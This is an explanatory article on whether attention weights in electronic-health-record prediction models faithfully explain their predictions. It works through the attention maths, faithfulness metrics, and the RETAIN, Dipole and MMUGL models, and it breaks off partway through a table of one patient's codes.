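# Attention scores as explanations in health-record prediction models

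## Health records, attention and what makes an explanation faithful

An electronic health record is the digital file that a hospital or clinic keeps on a patient. Researchers train neural networks on large numbers of these records to predict outcomes such as death in hospital, a return within thirty days, or a diagnosis at the next visit. Many of these networks contain attention, a component that gives each item in the record a weight between 0 and 1, so that items with higher weights count for more in the calculation. Developers often show clinicians the weights as the reasons for a prediction. Researchers have argued since at least 2019 over whether this interpretation is justified.

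### What a record holds

A prediction model treats a health record as a sequence of visits, each a hospital stay or clinic encounter. The model receives each visit as a set of codes, sometimes with staff notes. Diagnosis codes come from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). In its ninth revision, 038.9 is unspecified septicaemia and 414.01 is a form of coronary artery disease. Related diseases have neighbouring numbers, so a developer can pool the lung disease codes, 460 to 519, and report one figure for "respiratory diseases". Medication codes usually come from the World Health Organization's Anatomical Therapeutic Chemical classification (ATC), which has a similar tree structure. For example, C03CA01 is the drug furosemide, C03 is the group of diuretics, and C covers all drugs for the heart and circulation. Notes are free text, but software can extract medical terms from them.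 Each diagnosis, medication or extracted term counts as one medical concept.

Most of the work on these models uses MIMIC, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, a family of de-identified datasets from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Any researcher who completes a training course and signs a data use agreement can use it. An older version, MIMIC-III, is still widely used. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes it as covering 38,597 adult patients and 49,785 hospital admissions from 2001 to 2012. These figures imply that at least 70 percent of the adults have a single admission, so a patient's "sequence of visits" often contains only one visit. MIMIC-IV is larger. Its October 2024 release covers 364,627 patients seen between 2008 and 2022 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024, *MIMIC-IV*).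 Of these, 223,452 had at least one hospital stay, for a total of 546,028 stays, and the rest only visited the emergency department.

How the data were recorded and processed affects any ranking built on them. Trained coders assign the diagnosis codes for billing after reading the signed notes, so the codes reflect billing as well as illness. One stay can have up to 39 codes, and Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, caution that the billing department has little incentive to list them in exact order of importance. MIMIC-IV contains medication orders but not ATC codes, so developers who want ATC groups have to map the orders themselves. Its notes, in a separate linked dataset, are discharge summaries and radiology reports; MIMIC-III also has progress notes. In both versions, the curators shifted all of a patient's dates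 by the same random amount, which hides the real dates but preserves the intervals between visits.

### From codes to a prediction

A network cannot compute with the string "N17.9", so it first replaces each code with a vector, a list of numbers that training has adjusted. Call the vector for code $i$ $v_i$. A small part of the network then computes a relevance value $e_i$ for each code, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the relevance values into attention weights:

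$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_j \exp(e_j)}$$

The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes the weights sum to one. Next the network multiplies each vector by its weight and adds up the results, which gives one vector for the whole record, $c = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$. For a yes-or-no outcome, the network then computes the predicted probability $p = \sigma(w \cdot c + b)$, where $w$ is a vector of output weights, $b$ is a constant, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1.

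Suppose a model predicts death in hospital for a patient with three codes: hyperlipidaemia (high blood fats), acute kidney failure and heart failure. In this invented example, their relevance values are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these values are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107, so the attention weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The vectors are (0.2, 0.8) for hyperlipidaemia, (3, 0) for kidney failure and (1, 0) for heart failure, so their weighted sum is (0.957, 0.532). With output weights (1, −1) and a constant of zero, the network computes 0.957 − 0.532 = 0.425. The sigmoid turns this into a probability of 0.605, so the model predicts death.

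### Self-attention, heads, layers and the CLS token

Many newer models are transformers, the architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for machine translation. A transformer uses self-attention, in which every input in the sequence gets its own set of weights over all the inputs. The network computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for each one. The relevance of code $j$ to code $i$ is the dot product of $i$'s query with $j$'s key. Written for all the inputs at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the calculation is

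$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key vector. Dividing by its square root stops the dot products from growing so large that the softmax becomes nearly flat and training stalls. The softmax and the weighted sum are the same as before, but the result is a new vector for every code, each one a mixture of the values of all the codes.

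A transformer runs several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. The heads' outputs go through a further transformation and into the next layer, which repeats the process on the mixed vectors. The encoder of Vaswani and colleagues had six layers of eight heads. BERT-base, a Google text model on which developers have built several clinical models, has twelve layers of twelve heads.

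Self-attention returns one vector per input, but a prediction about a patient needs a single vector. The common solution is to add an artificial input, the CLS token (for "classification"), which corresponds to nothing in the record, at the start of the sequence. Its vector builds up a summary of the other inputs layer by layer, and the final step computes the prediction from that vector alone. The weights from the CLS token to the other inputs are therefore an obvious choice for display, but they are a small fraction of all the attention weights. For a passage of 122 tokens (words or pieces of words), BERT-base computes about 2.1 million. The developer of a display has to select some of these or average them over heads and layers, so the attention score that a clinician sees depends on that choice as well as on the model.

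### Why the weights look like reasons, and what they leave out

Attention weights are easy to present as an explanation. None is negative and they sum to one, so a screen can show them as percentages. They also require no extra computation, since the model produces them anyway, while explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP need to run the model many more times on altered inputs. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that self-attention might make models more interpretable as a "side benefit". Kim, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Limitations of Deep Learning Attention Mechanisms in Clinical Research*, spell out the usual interpretation for clinicians, in which a variable with a weight of 1 is the only one the model uses and a variable with a weight of 0 plays no part.

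In the simplest models, that reading holds at the extremes, but real weights fall in between, where it is less reliable. One reason is that the weights in each patient's record sum to one whether the codes hardly affect the prediction or determine it. The average weight is also 0.33 in a record with three codes and 0.026 in a record with 39, so a weight of 0.1 is low in the first record and high in the second.

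More serious is what happens to the vectors after the weighting. In the three-code example it is possible to work out each code's contribution, the signed amount that it adds to the output before the sigmoid:

| Code | Attention weight | Weight × vector length | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperlipidaemia | 0.665 | 0.549 | −0.399 |
| Acute kidney failure | 0.245 | 0.734 | +0.734 |
| Heart failure | 0.090 | 0.090 | +0.090 |

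Hyperlipidaemia receives two thirds of the attention but lowers the predicted risk. A clinician who saw "67%" beside it, under a prediction of death, would think it was the main factor raising that risk.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this kind of reversal occurs. They removed or masked the input with the largest attention weight and checked whether the probability of the predicted class fell, as it should if that input had supported the prediction. They counted a rise as a violation. For raw attention (the weights with no correction), the violation rate was 0.28 on news articles, 0.31 on Yelp reviews and 0.40 on questions about images. None of these data are clinical. The top-weighted input supported the prediction more often than not, but a reader can't tell from the weights in which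 cases it counted against the prediction.

A gradient is the change in a model's output for a small change in one of its inputs. Unlike an attention weight, it can be positive or negative. In the same tests, multiplying each weight by its gradient cut the violation rates to between 0.02 and 0.06. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) try this idea, called gradient-weighted attention, on MIMIC-IV in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*.

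The weights also don't reflect the size of the vectors they multiply. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* that a large weight on a very short vector adds almost nothing to the sum. They ran BERT-base on 992 passages from Wikipedia and compared each attention weight with the length of the vector it multiplied. For the separator token, which BERT places after each paragraph, larger weights tended to go with shorter vectors (rank correlation −0.69). Earlier researchers had puzzled over why BERT gives such large weights to a token with no content, and the answer seems to be that these weights move very little information. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06, so this pattern is mostly limited to special tokens and punctuation. Vector lengths still vary among ordinary words, though, so the same weight can add more for one word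 than for another.

In the table above, multiplying each weight by the length of its vector correctly puts kidney failure first. But it doesn't show that hyperlipidaemia pushes the prediction the other way, because a length is never negative. Liu and colleagues tested this correction and found that it and raw attention had the worst violation rates among the attention-based methods.

The contributions in the example are easy to compute because only one output step follows the weighted sum. Kim and colleagues explain that a further layer can change how much each variable affects the output. If that layer multiplies the most heavily weighted variable by numbers near zero, the variable has almost no effect, while large multipliers can amplify a variable with very little weight. The researchers advise developers to design models without such a layer between the weighted inputs and the output.

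The structure of a transformer conflicts with that advice. After the first layer, the vector at the position of "acute kidney failure" also contains information from the other codes, so an attention weight on that position in layer five does not apply to that code alone. When Liu and colleagues added layers to their text models, violation rates rose for almost every explanation method they tested.

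### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

A clinician looking at a highlighted record can notice when the highlights make no medical sense, but can't see whether the model used them. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to a person, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. An explanation can have either one without the other. Their worst case is a plausible but unfaithful explanation given to someone who believes it shows the model's reasoning and has a serious decision to make. Their example is a judge with a prediction of reoffending, but the same concern applies to a doctor with a prediction of death. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence*,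 apply the distinction to biomedicine, where they treat faithfulness as more important and plausibility as desirable but not indispensable.

Asking doctors whether an explanation looks right therefore does not test its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people could tell by inspection how the model worked, they would not need the explanation. Suppose a model relies on a quirk of one hospital's billing. Doctors would reject a faithful explanation that highlighted the quirk and approve of an unfaithful one that highlighted sepsis. Measuring whether an explanation improves users' decisions does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the predictions that came with highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, even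 though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked.

Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is a simplification and has to lose something, so a critic can always find an input on which it fails. On this view, experiments that swap a model's attention weights without changing its output are further counterexamples of this kind. Jacovi and Goldberg would prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input, and whether that is enough for its intended use. Rizzo and colleagues are blunter about attention, writing that research has disproved the reading of a weight as the importance of an input. That reading does fail as a general rule. But a method whose top input supports the prediction in about 70 percent of cases, as on the Yelp reviews, is still informative, and a graded measure can reflect that,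 unlike a verdict of "disproved".

### Measuring faithfulness by removal

The usual graded measures come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each answer. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that model $m$ gives to its predicted class $j$ for input $x$, and let $r$ be the part of the input that an explanation ranks as important. Then

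$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the input with $r$ taken out. Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when the important part goes, and a faithful explanation should make it large. Sufficiency is the drop when only the important part stays, and it should be small. (The name misleads a little, since a low value means that the selected part was sufficient.) Either number can be negative if the probability rises instead.

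In the three-code example the model gave death a probability of 0.605. One explanation might rank the codes by attention weight and another by contribution. Keeping or removing just the top code, and letting the softmax share out the weights again among whatever codes remain, gives these results:

| Top-ranked code | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability with it alone | Sufficiency |
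|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperlipidaemia (by attention weight) | 0.921 | −0.316 | 0.354 | 0.251 |
| Acute kidney failure (by contribution) | 0.399 | 0.206 | 0.953 | −0.348 |

The ranking by contribution scores better on both measures. In practice, evaluations remove more than one code. DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of the tokens in turn, average the drops, and compare the result with the average for a random ranking.

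One of their datasets consists of articles on randomised medical trials, and the task is to decide whether a treatment raised an outcome, lowered it or made no significant difference. Attention agreed with the evidence that human annotators had marked far better than any other method did, scoring 0.506 on a measure of agreement where random rankings scored 0.014. But its comprehensiveness was −0.002, no better than the −0.001 of a random ranking. Attention therefore seems plausible but not faithful here, though the model was weak and removing words hardly changed its predictions, whichever method chose them. On movie reviews, with a much more accurate model, attention's comprehensiveness was 0.129, compared with 0.058 for random rankings and 0.187 for LIME, so it carried some information there, though less than LIME did.

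Removal tests also have weaknesses, and some are worse for health records than for movie reviews. The tests assume that the parts of an input contribute independently, which is rarely true of a health record. If a patient has a code for heart failure and another for the furosemide that treats it, a model may get much the same information from either. Removing one then changes the prediction little, even if the model was using it. Averaging can also hide a reversed sign at the top of the ranking, because the inputs just below it usually push the prediction in the direction their weights suggest. Liu and colleagues found that sufficiency scores were nearly the same for explanations that failed their sign test and those that passed.

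A record with half its codes removed may also resemble no real patient, and a model can respond to it arbitrarily. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) demonstrates this problem by adding a procedure to a model that detects cut-down inputs and adjusts the output for them, without changing performance on complete inputs. On the same set of trial articles, comprehensiveness rose from 0.13 to 0.61 for attention and from 0.05 to 0.65 for a random ranking, while the model's accuracy score stayed at 58.2. No one is likely to do this to a hospital model on purpose, but models also differ by accident in how they handle incomplete records, so it is safer to compare two explanation methods on one model than to compare the scores of two models.

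## How RETAIN turns attention weights into a contribution for each code

Each code's contribution in the three-code example was easy to work out because the output was calculated directly from the weighted sum. *RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016), short for "reverse time attention", presents a model that keeps this property while processing a patient's whole history. The model helped to make attention a selling point in health-record prediction. Its developers, at Georgia Tech and the Californian health provider Sutter Health, wanted the accuracy of a recurrent neural network and the kind of reasons a doctor can get from a simpler model. Li and Padman (2025), in *Chain-of-Influence*, still call it the foundational model in this area. Other researchers have adapted it to predict premature birth, in *PredictPTB*, and long hospital stays after surgery, in *Predicting Postoperative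 Hospital Stays Using Nursing Narratives*.

### Five steps from a record to a prediction

A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each item to the next. An ordinary RNN computes its prediction from the last hidden state, where the codes from all the visits are too mixed to separate. RETAIN uses its two RNNs only to produce weights, and the codes themselves reach the output by a simpler route.

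Let $x_j$ be a list with a 1 for each code in visit $j$ and a 0 for every other code. The calculation then has five steps:

1. Embedding: $v_j = W_{emb}\,x_j$. The matrix $W_{emb}$ has one column for each code, so the visit's vector is the sum of its codes' vectors.
2. Visit weights: the first RNN runs through the visit vectors from the latest to the earliest. A linear step turns its hidden state at each visit into a relevance value $e_j$, and a softmax turns these values into the weights $\alpha_j$, one per visit.
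3. Variable weights: the second RNN runs in the same backward order, and its hidden state $h_j$ gives $\beta_j = \tanh(W_\beta h_j + b_\beta)$. This is a list of numbers between −1 and 1, one for each coordinate of the visit's vector.
4. Weighted sum: $c = \sum_j \alpha_j\,\beta_j \odot v_j$, where $\odot$ multiplies two lists coordinate by coordinate.
5. Output: $p = \sigma(Wc + b)$ for a single yes-or-no outcome such as heart failure, where $W$ holds the output weights and $b$ is a constant.

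Choi and colleagues call both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ attention, but only the $\alpha$ values come from a softmax, so the $\beta$ values can be negative and need not sum to one. Each $\beta$ value applies to a coordinate of the vector rather than to a code. Two codes in the same visit share the same $\beta$, and their contributions differ only because their own vectors differ.

The reverse order imitates a doctor who works back from the present. It also matters when a model makes a new prediction after every visit, because in forward order the first visit would get the same relevance value and the same $\beta$ each time, whatever came later. Reversing the order doesn't seem to matter much for accuracy. *Enhancing the Interpretability of Deep Models in Heathcare Through Attention* (2020), which adapts RETAIN to forecast blood glucose, found no benefit from it, and Kwon, Choi and colleagues (2018),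 in *RetainVis*, run their version in both directions.

### The contribution formula

Write $s = Wc + b$ for the number that goes into the sigmoid. This is the log-odds of the outcome, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Substituting steps 1 and 4 gives

$$s = b + W\sum_j \alpha_j\,\beta_j \odot \sum_k x_{j,k}\,W_{emb}[:,k]$$

where $W_{emb}[:,k]$ is the vector of code $k$. Every operation here is a multiplication or an addition, so the sums can move to the front:

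$$s = b + \sum_j\sum_k \alpha_j\,W\big(\beta_j \odot W_{emb}[:,k]\big)\,x_{j,k}$$

Each term belongs to one code at one visit, and that term is the code's contribution:

$$\omega_{j,k} = \alpha_j\,W\big(\beta_j \odot W_{emb}[:,k]\big)\,x_{j,k}$$

A code's vector is the same for every patient. The visit's $\beta$ stretches, shrinks or flips the vector's coordinates, the output weights $W$ convert the result into an amount of risk, and $\alpha$ scales the whole visit up or down. If a code is only recorded as present, $x_{j,k}$ is 1 and doesn't change the contribution. For a laboratory value, $x_{j,k}$ is the measurement, so the same coefficient yields a larger contribution for a higher reading.

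The contributions and the constant add up exactly to the log-odds. A contribution of +0.5 multiplies the odds of the outcome by about 1.65, and a contribution of −0.5 divides them by the same number. If a model predicts several outcomes, $W$ has a row for each, so one code can raise the score for diabetes and lower the score for heart failure. RETAIN puts no further layer between the weighted inputs and the output, as Kim and colleagues advise.

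### Why a visit's weight misleads on its own

Take an invented patient with two visits and one code at each. Let the output weights be (1, −1) and the constant zero.

| Code | α | Code's vector | β | W(β ⊙ vector) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure (earlier visit) | 0.7 | (0.5, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.1 | +0.07 |
| Routine check-up (later visit) | 0.3 | (0.5, 0.8) | (−0.6, 0.75) | −0.9 | −0.27 |

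As in the three-code example, the larger weight is misleading. It belongs to the earlier visit, but the later visit moves the log-odds almost four times as far, and in the opposite direction. The total is −0.20, a predicted risk of 45 percent. Choi and colleagues recognise that $\alpha$ can't explain why a visit is influential, but they still use it to identify influential visits. In this example, it doesn't identify the more influential visit.

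*Dipole* (Ma, You and colleagues, 2017), a well-known successor to RETAIN, returns to using the attention weights themselves as the explanation. It predicts the categories of code that will appear at a patient's next visit, using insurance claims from Medicaid, the US public programme for people on low incomes. In one case from the paper's diabetes dataset, the model gave four earlier visits the weights 0.2386, 0.0824, 0.3028 and 0.3762. Ma and colleagues conclude that the first, third and fourth visits "significantly contribute" to the prediction. This reading looks sensible, because the first and third visits contained high blood pressure, the fourth contained diabetes, and the next visit contained diabetes and hypertensive heart disease.

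Dipole's structure doesn't support reading an attention weight as a visit's contribution to a prediction. The weights apply to the hidden states of an RNN that runs in both directions, so each hidden state mixes information from several visits. Ma and colleagues assign each weight to the visit after the one whose hidden state it multiplies, because they treat that state as an estimate of the next visit. The current visit's hidden state also enters the output calculation unweighted, and a nonlinear step follows. The model predicts more than 400 categories from a single set of weights, so the weight of 0.3762 is the same for diabetes as for a category to which the model gives a low probability.

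In exchange, Dipole was more accurate than RETAIN. Its best versions reached 46.5 percent on the diabetes data and 48.1 percent on a general Medicaid dataset, against 43.7 and 46.7 percent for RETAIN. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) also present the weight vectors themselves as the importance of visits and variables in *DeepMPM*, a later model that predicts death in hospital and has two levels of attention like RETAIN's.

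### The heart failure study

Choi and colleagues tested RETAIN on primary care patients at Sutter Health. The data covered 3,884 patients later diagnosed with heart failure and 28,903 controls matched to them by sex, age and location. Each model received the codes from the 18 months before the diagnosis, or before the same date for the matched controls. They scored each model by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that it gives a randomly chosen case a higher risk than a randomly chosen control. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

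| Model | Input | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Total count of each code | 0.7900 |
| Simple neural network | Total count of each code | 0.8256 |
| RNN | Sequence of visits | 0.8706 |
| RNN with reverse-time visit weights only | Sequence of visits | 0.8717 |
| RETAIN | Sequence of visits | 0.8705 |

The last three are indistinguishable, given standard deviations of about 0.008. RETAIN's lead over logistic regression is much larger, but logistic regression received no information about the order of the visits. The simple neural network also lacked this information and still closed almost half of the gap, so RETAIN's advantage comes partly from using the order of the visits and partly from not being limited to adding up counts.

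Whether this structure makes predictions worse depends on the task. Kwon and colleagues, who include two of RETAIN's developers, also found that RETAIN did about as well as an RNN at predicting heart failure in Korean insurance records (0.905 against 0.906). When Choi and colleagues predicted the diagnoses at the next visit, RETAIN's top five guesses included 54.3 percent of them on average, compared with 55.2 percent for the RNN. On a different heart failure dataset, *Incorporating medical code descriptions for diagnosis prediction in healthcare* reports that RETAIN had the lowest precision and accuracy of the models compared, and suggests that its direct route from visit vectors to prediction may be the reason. When Kwon and colleagues tried to predict the main illness at a patient's next visit, RETAIN did no better than always guessing the patient's most frequent one.

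### One patient's record

Choi and colleagues chose one test patient who developed heart failure to demonstrate the contributions. The patient's early visits were for skin problems, including the removal of a lesion. Later visits were for a heart rhythm disorder, heart valve disease and narrowed coronary arteries. In a plot of each code's contribution over time, the skin codes are close to zero and the recent heart codes are well above it.

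The predicted risk was 0.2474, about twice the 12 percent share of cases in the study. This isn't the risk an ordinary patient with this record would face, because heart failure is much rarer outside the dataset that Choi and colleagues assembled to study it.

They then changed the record in two ways. First, they reversed the order of the visits, so that the heart disease came first and the skin problems last. The risk fell to 9.0 percent, and the heart codes still contributed positively, but less. Logistic regression on code counts would have predicted the same risk for both orders. Second, they kept the original order and added antiarrhythmics, which treat rhythm disorders, and anticoagulants, which prevent clots, from day 219 onwards. Both groups of medication contributed negatively, and the risk fell from its original level to 21.65 percent. In log-odds, the reversal lowered the prediction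 by 1.20, about seven times as much as the medications, which lowered it by 0.17.

The second result shows that this model gives a history like this one a slightly lower score with these prescriptions than without them. Choi and colleagues take it to suggest that proper medication can help the patient reduce the risk of heart failure. That could be true, since an untreated rhythm disorder can weaken the heart, but the experiment didn't test it, because it changed only the patient's record.

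Evidence from a modified version of RETAIN counts against reading the sign of a contribution as a treatment effect. Kwon and colleagues added time intervals and a second set of code vectors to the model, then averaged each code's contribution to the heart failure prediction over all its occurrences. Bisoprolol had the highest average of any prescription, at +0.523, and carvedilol had +0.157. Doctors use both drugs to treat heart disease, so the model has probably learned that people who take them already have heart trouble, not that the drugs cause heart failure. A negative contribution can arise in the same way, for example if patients who receive a drug are under closer care than other patients.

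The clinical literature also gives no reason to assume that the added drugs protect against heart failure. The Japanese *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias* warns that class I antiarrhythmics weaken the heart's contractions and that patients with heart failure should not take them. The review *Novel Anti-arrhythmic Medications in the Treatment of Atrial Fibrillation* describes two trials of another antiarrhythmic, dronedarone, in which heart failure events or hospital admissions increased. The guideline's warning is about people who already have heart failure, so it doesn't show what would have happened to this patient. RETAIN couldn't have shown this either, because all antiarrhythmics share one input and therefore one vector.

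### Adding contributions up by category

Choi and colleagues chose to have codes share inputs. Before training, they used standard classification software to reduce about 14,000 diagnosis codes to 283 groups, 9,000 procedure codes to 238, and 151,000 medication codes to fewer than 100. Grouping makes the model smaller and gives it more examples of each input. It also makes the display easier to read, because the inputs are already categories such as "cardiac dysrhythmia", but nobody can later divide a group's contribution among its member codes.

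Developers who want both levels can train on individual codes and pool the scores afterwards. With signed contributions this is exact. For any category $G$, the total is

$$\Omega_G = \sum_j \sum_{k \in G} \omega_{j,k}$$

and if every code belongs to one category, the totals and the constant still add up to the log-odds. Sums of attention weights have no such link to the output. A total can still hide things, of course. If one lung disease code adds 0.4 and another subtracts 0.4, "respiratory diseases" scores zero although both codes mattered.

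Frequent codes also accumulate large totals. Kwon and colleagues ranked diagnoses by their contribution to heart failure predictions. Hypertensive diseases came first by average total per patient (0.532) but fourth by average per occurrence (0.134), behind obesity, a group of infectious diseases and ischaemic heart disease. Both rankings use the same contributions, so a reader has to know whether a category scores highly because each entry contributes a lot or because there are many entries.

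Fang, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Hierarchical Attention Network for Medical Condition Identification*, apply this kind of summing to a patient's history. They work at Elevance Health, a US insurer, and trained their model on claims and health records from 292,968 members to predict stage 3 chronic kidney disease in 2020 from the previous three years. Instead of grouping the codes first, they used them in their raw form, which gave the model more than 45,000 different diagnosis codes. Three softmax weights multiply each code's vector: one for the code within its visit, one for the visit, and one for the type of code (diagnosis, procedure, laboratory test or medication). As in RETAIN, the weighted sum leads straight to the output, so the contribution is the product of the three weights and the code's own effect on the score:

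$$w_{ijk} = \alpha^{(type)}_i\,\alpha^{(visit)}_{ij}\,\alpha^{(code)}_{ijk}\;W\,v_{ijk}$$

On claims alone, the model reached an AUC of 0.900, against 0.889 for LightGBM, a method based on decision trees.

Their example, Patient A, had 306 codes over 36 visits and a predicted risk of 0.414. Fang and colleagues add up each code's contributions over the visits and list those larger than 0.01 in size. Grouping their figures by type gives the following totals:

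| Type | Codes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tests | High creatinine (+0.657), low kidney filtration rate (+0.527) | +1.184 |
| Procedures | Two routine office visits | −0.570 |
| Diagnoses | General examination with normal findings (−0.396), cataract (−0.047) | −0.443 |
| Medications | Amlodipine, a blood pressure drug | −0.147 |

The listed contributions sum to +0.024, but a risk of 0.414 corresponds to log-odds of −0.347. The remaining −0.37 must come from the constant and from nearly 300 entries too small to list. A cut-off that excludes only small contributions can still leave out a sizeable part of the prediction.

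This model is more rigid than RETAIN. It has no $\beta$, and softmax weights are never negative, so the sign of a contribution depends only on the code. Amlodipine, for example, lowers the score for every patient who takes it. The weights within a visit also depend only on the codes' vectors, so creatinine contributes 1.25 times as much as filtration in each of the four pairs of abnormal results in Patient A's record.

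Fang and colleagues read the negative signs much as Choi and colleagues did, as evidence that office visits and proper medication reduced the patient's risk. By the same logic, the insulin product in their list of the ten codes that raise risk most would be bad for the kidneys, but it more probably marks people with advanced diabetes. The list is still very useful as a description of the model. An existing diagnosis of stage 3 chronic kidney disease ranks first, with an average contribution of +1.289. Much of the model's success must therefore come from recognising people who already have the condition, which a doctor hoping for an early warning would want to know.

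### What happens when a code is deleted

A clinician who sees a contribution of −0.27 beside "routine check-up" may suppose that without the check-up the log-odds would be 0.27 higher. The formula doesn't guarantee this. Choi and colleagues derive it by holding $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fixed, as if they were the settled attention of a doctor, but both RNNs take the same codes as input. If someone deletes a code and runs the model again, the weights change too. Writing $\omega'$ for the contributions after the deletion, the full effect of having code $k$ at visit $j$ is

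$$s - s' = \omega_{j,k} + \sum_{\text{other codes}} (\omega - \omega')$$

The formula gives only the first term. In the invented example, deleting the check-up leaves one visit, and a softmax over one visit always gives a weight of 1. Even if $\beta$ stayed the same, the contribution of high blood pressure would rise from 0.07 to 0.10, and the log-odds would rise by 0.30 instead of 0.27. That error is small, but deleting the check-up can also change the $\beta$ of every earlier visit, because the second RNN processes later visits first. If the new $\beta$ changed the 0.1 in the first row of the table to 0.5, the log-odds would rise by 0.70.

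In the medication experiment, Choi and colleagues report that adding the two drug groups also reduced the contributions of heart valve disease and the rhythm disorder at the last visit. The risk therefore fell both because the drugs had negative contributions and because the existing codes contributed less.

Reversing the order of the visits changes no code and no code's vector, so the whole fall from 24.7 to 9.0 percent came through $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Choi and colleagues write that they hand "a considerable portion of the prediction responsibility" to the process that generates these weights. That process uses two ordinary RNNs, which are as hard to interpret as the ones RETAIN was meant to improve on. The formula divides up the final score exactly, but it doesn't show a doctor which codes caused a visit to receive a high weight or a coordinate to change sign. The weights are the nonlinear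 part of a structure that *Enhancing the Interpretability of Deep Models in Heathcare Through Attention* calls "almost-linear".

To see how the prediction would change without a code, a user has to remove the code and run the model again. Kwon and colleagues built this into their display, where users can add or remove codes or change the date of a visit, then see the new prediction and contributions.

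In some newer models that keep RETAIN's weights, the contributions no longer add up exactly to the model's output. *RePrompT* (2026) uses RETAIN to condense a record into a vector, which then passes through the many layers of a language model before the prediction. Li and Padman put transformer layers between the contributions and the prediction, but still compute a score from $\alpha$, $\beta$ and the input vectors. Their score also omits the output weights, so a positive score no longer means a higher risk. The score does carry some information about importance. In their data on 1,422 kidney patients, masking the highest-scoring variable changed the log-odds by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.11 for a low-scoring one. They measured only the size of the change, not whether each variable had raised or lowered the risk.

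## How MMUGL ranks disease categories, medication categories and reports for one patient

A developer can sum RETAIN's contributions by category because they add up to the model's output. A transformer's attention weights don't, so getting one score for "respiratory diseases" requires choosing a rule for pooling them. MMUGL (Multi-Modal UMLS Graph Learning) is a model from ETH Zürich that predicts diagnoses and medications from MIMIC-III records. In *Multi-modal Graph Learning over UMLS Knowledge Graphs*, Burger, Rätsch and Kuznetsova (2023) use its attention weights to rank the disease categories, medication categories and clinical reports of a single hospital visit, so they had to choose such a rule.

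### From codes and reports to a prediction

For each visit, MMUGL takes the disease codes, the medication codes and the medical concepts mentioned in the reports. A program called QuickUMLS finds these concepts by searching the reports for terms in the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a US database that links many medical vocabularies and gives each concept one identifier. Another program, NegEx, uses rules to decide whether the text affirms or denies each concept, because "no evidence of pneumonia" contains the same term as "pneumonia". The model receives this result as an extra 0 or 1 attached to the concept's vector.

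The vectors come from a graph of 87,445 UMLS concepts joined by 261,212 links. A language model, SapBERT, turns each concept's short description into a vector. A graph neural network then mixes that vector with those of linked concepts. Tracheomalacia, a softening of the windpipe, therefore tends to get a vector similar to those of related airway conditions, even if few patients in the data have it.

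Next comes the visit encoder, a small transformer that condenses each list into one vector. It processes the disease codes, the medication codes and the report concepts in three separate runs, with the same learned parameters each time and a CLS token added to the list. For a list of type $*$ (disease, medication or note), the summary is

$$v(*) = \text{Transformer}\big(f(C(*))\big)[\text{CLS}]$$

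where $C(*)$ is the list, $f$ looks up the vectors, and [CLS] means that the model keeps only the output at the position of the CLS token. The encoder receives no information about order, so it treats each list as a set.

MMUGL places the three summaries side by side to represent the visit. For most tasks, an RNN then runs across the patient's visits, another attention step combines its hidden states, and further layers compute the prediction.

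Burger and colleagues first pretrain MMUGL to reconstruct a visit's disease and medication codes from the summaries while some of the input codes are hidden or swapped. They then fine-tune it for a specific task, such as predicting whether a future visit will include a heart failure code. The best version reached an AUC of 0.876 on that task, compared with 0.827 for RETAIN on the same patients.

### The rankings for one visit

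The example patient's visit has six disease codes and eight medication codes. Sorted by ICD chapter and by main ATC group, they are:

| Category | Codes |
|---|---|
| Respiratory diseases | 519.1 (other diseases of the trachea and bronchus), 496 (chronic airway obstruction) |
| Circulatory diseases | 414.01 (coronary artery disease), 401.9 (high blood pressure), 443.9 (peripheral vascular disease) |
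| Supplementary ICD codes | V45.82 (earlier coronary angioplasty) |
| A: digestive system and metabolism | A02BC (acid reducers), A06AD (laxatives), A07EA (steroids acting in the gut) |
| B: blood | B01AB (heparins), B05CX (irrigating solutions) |
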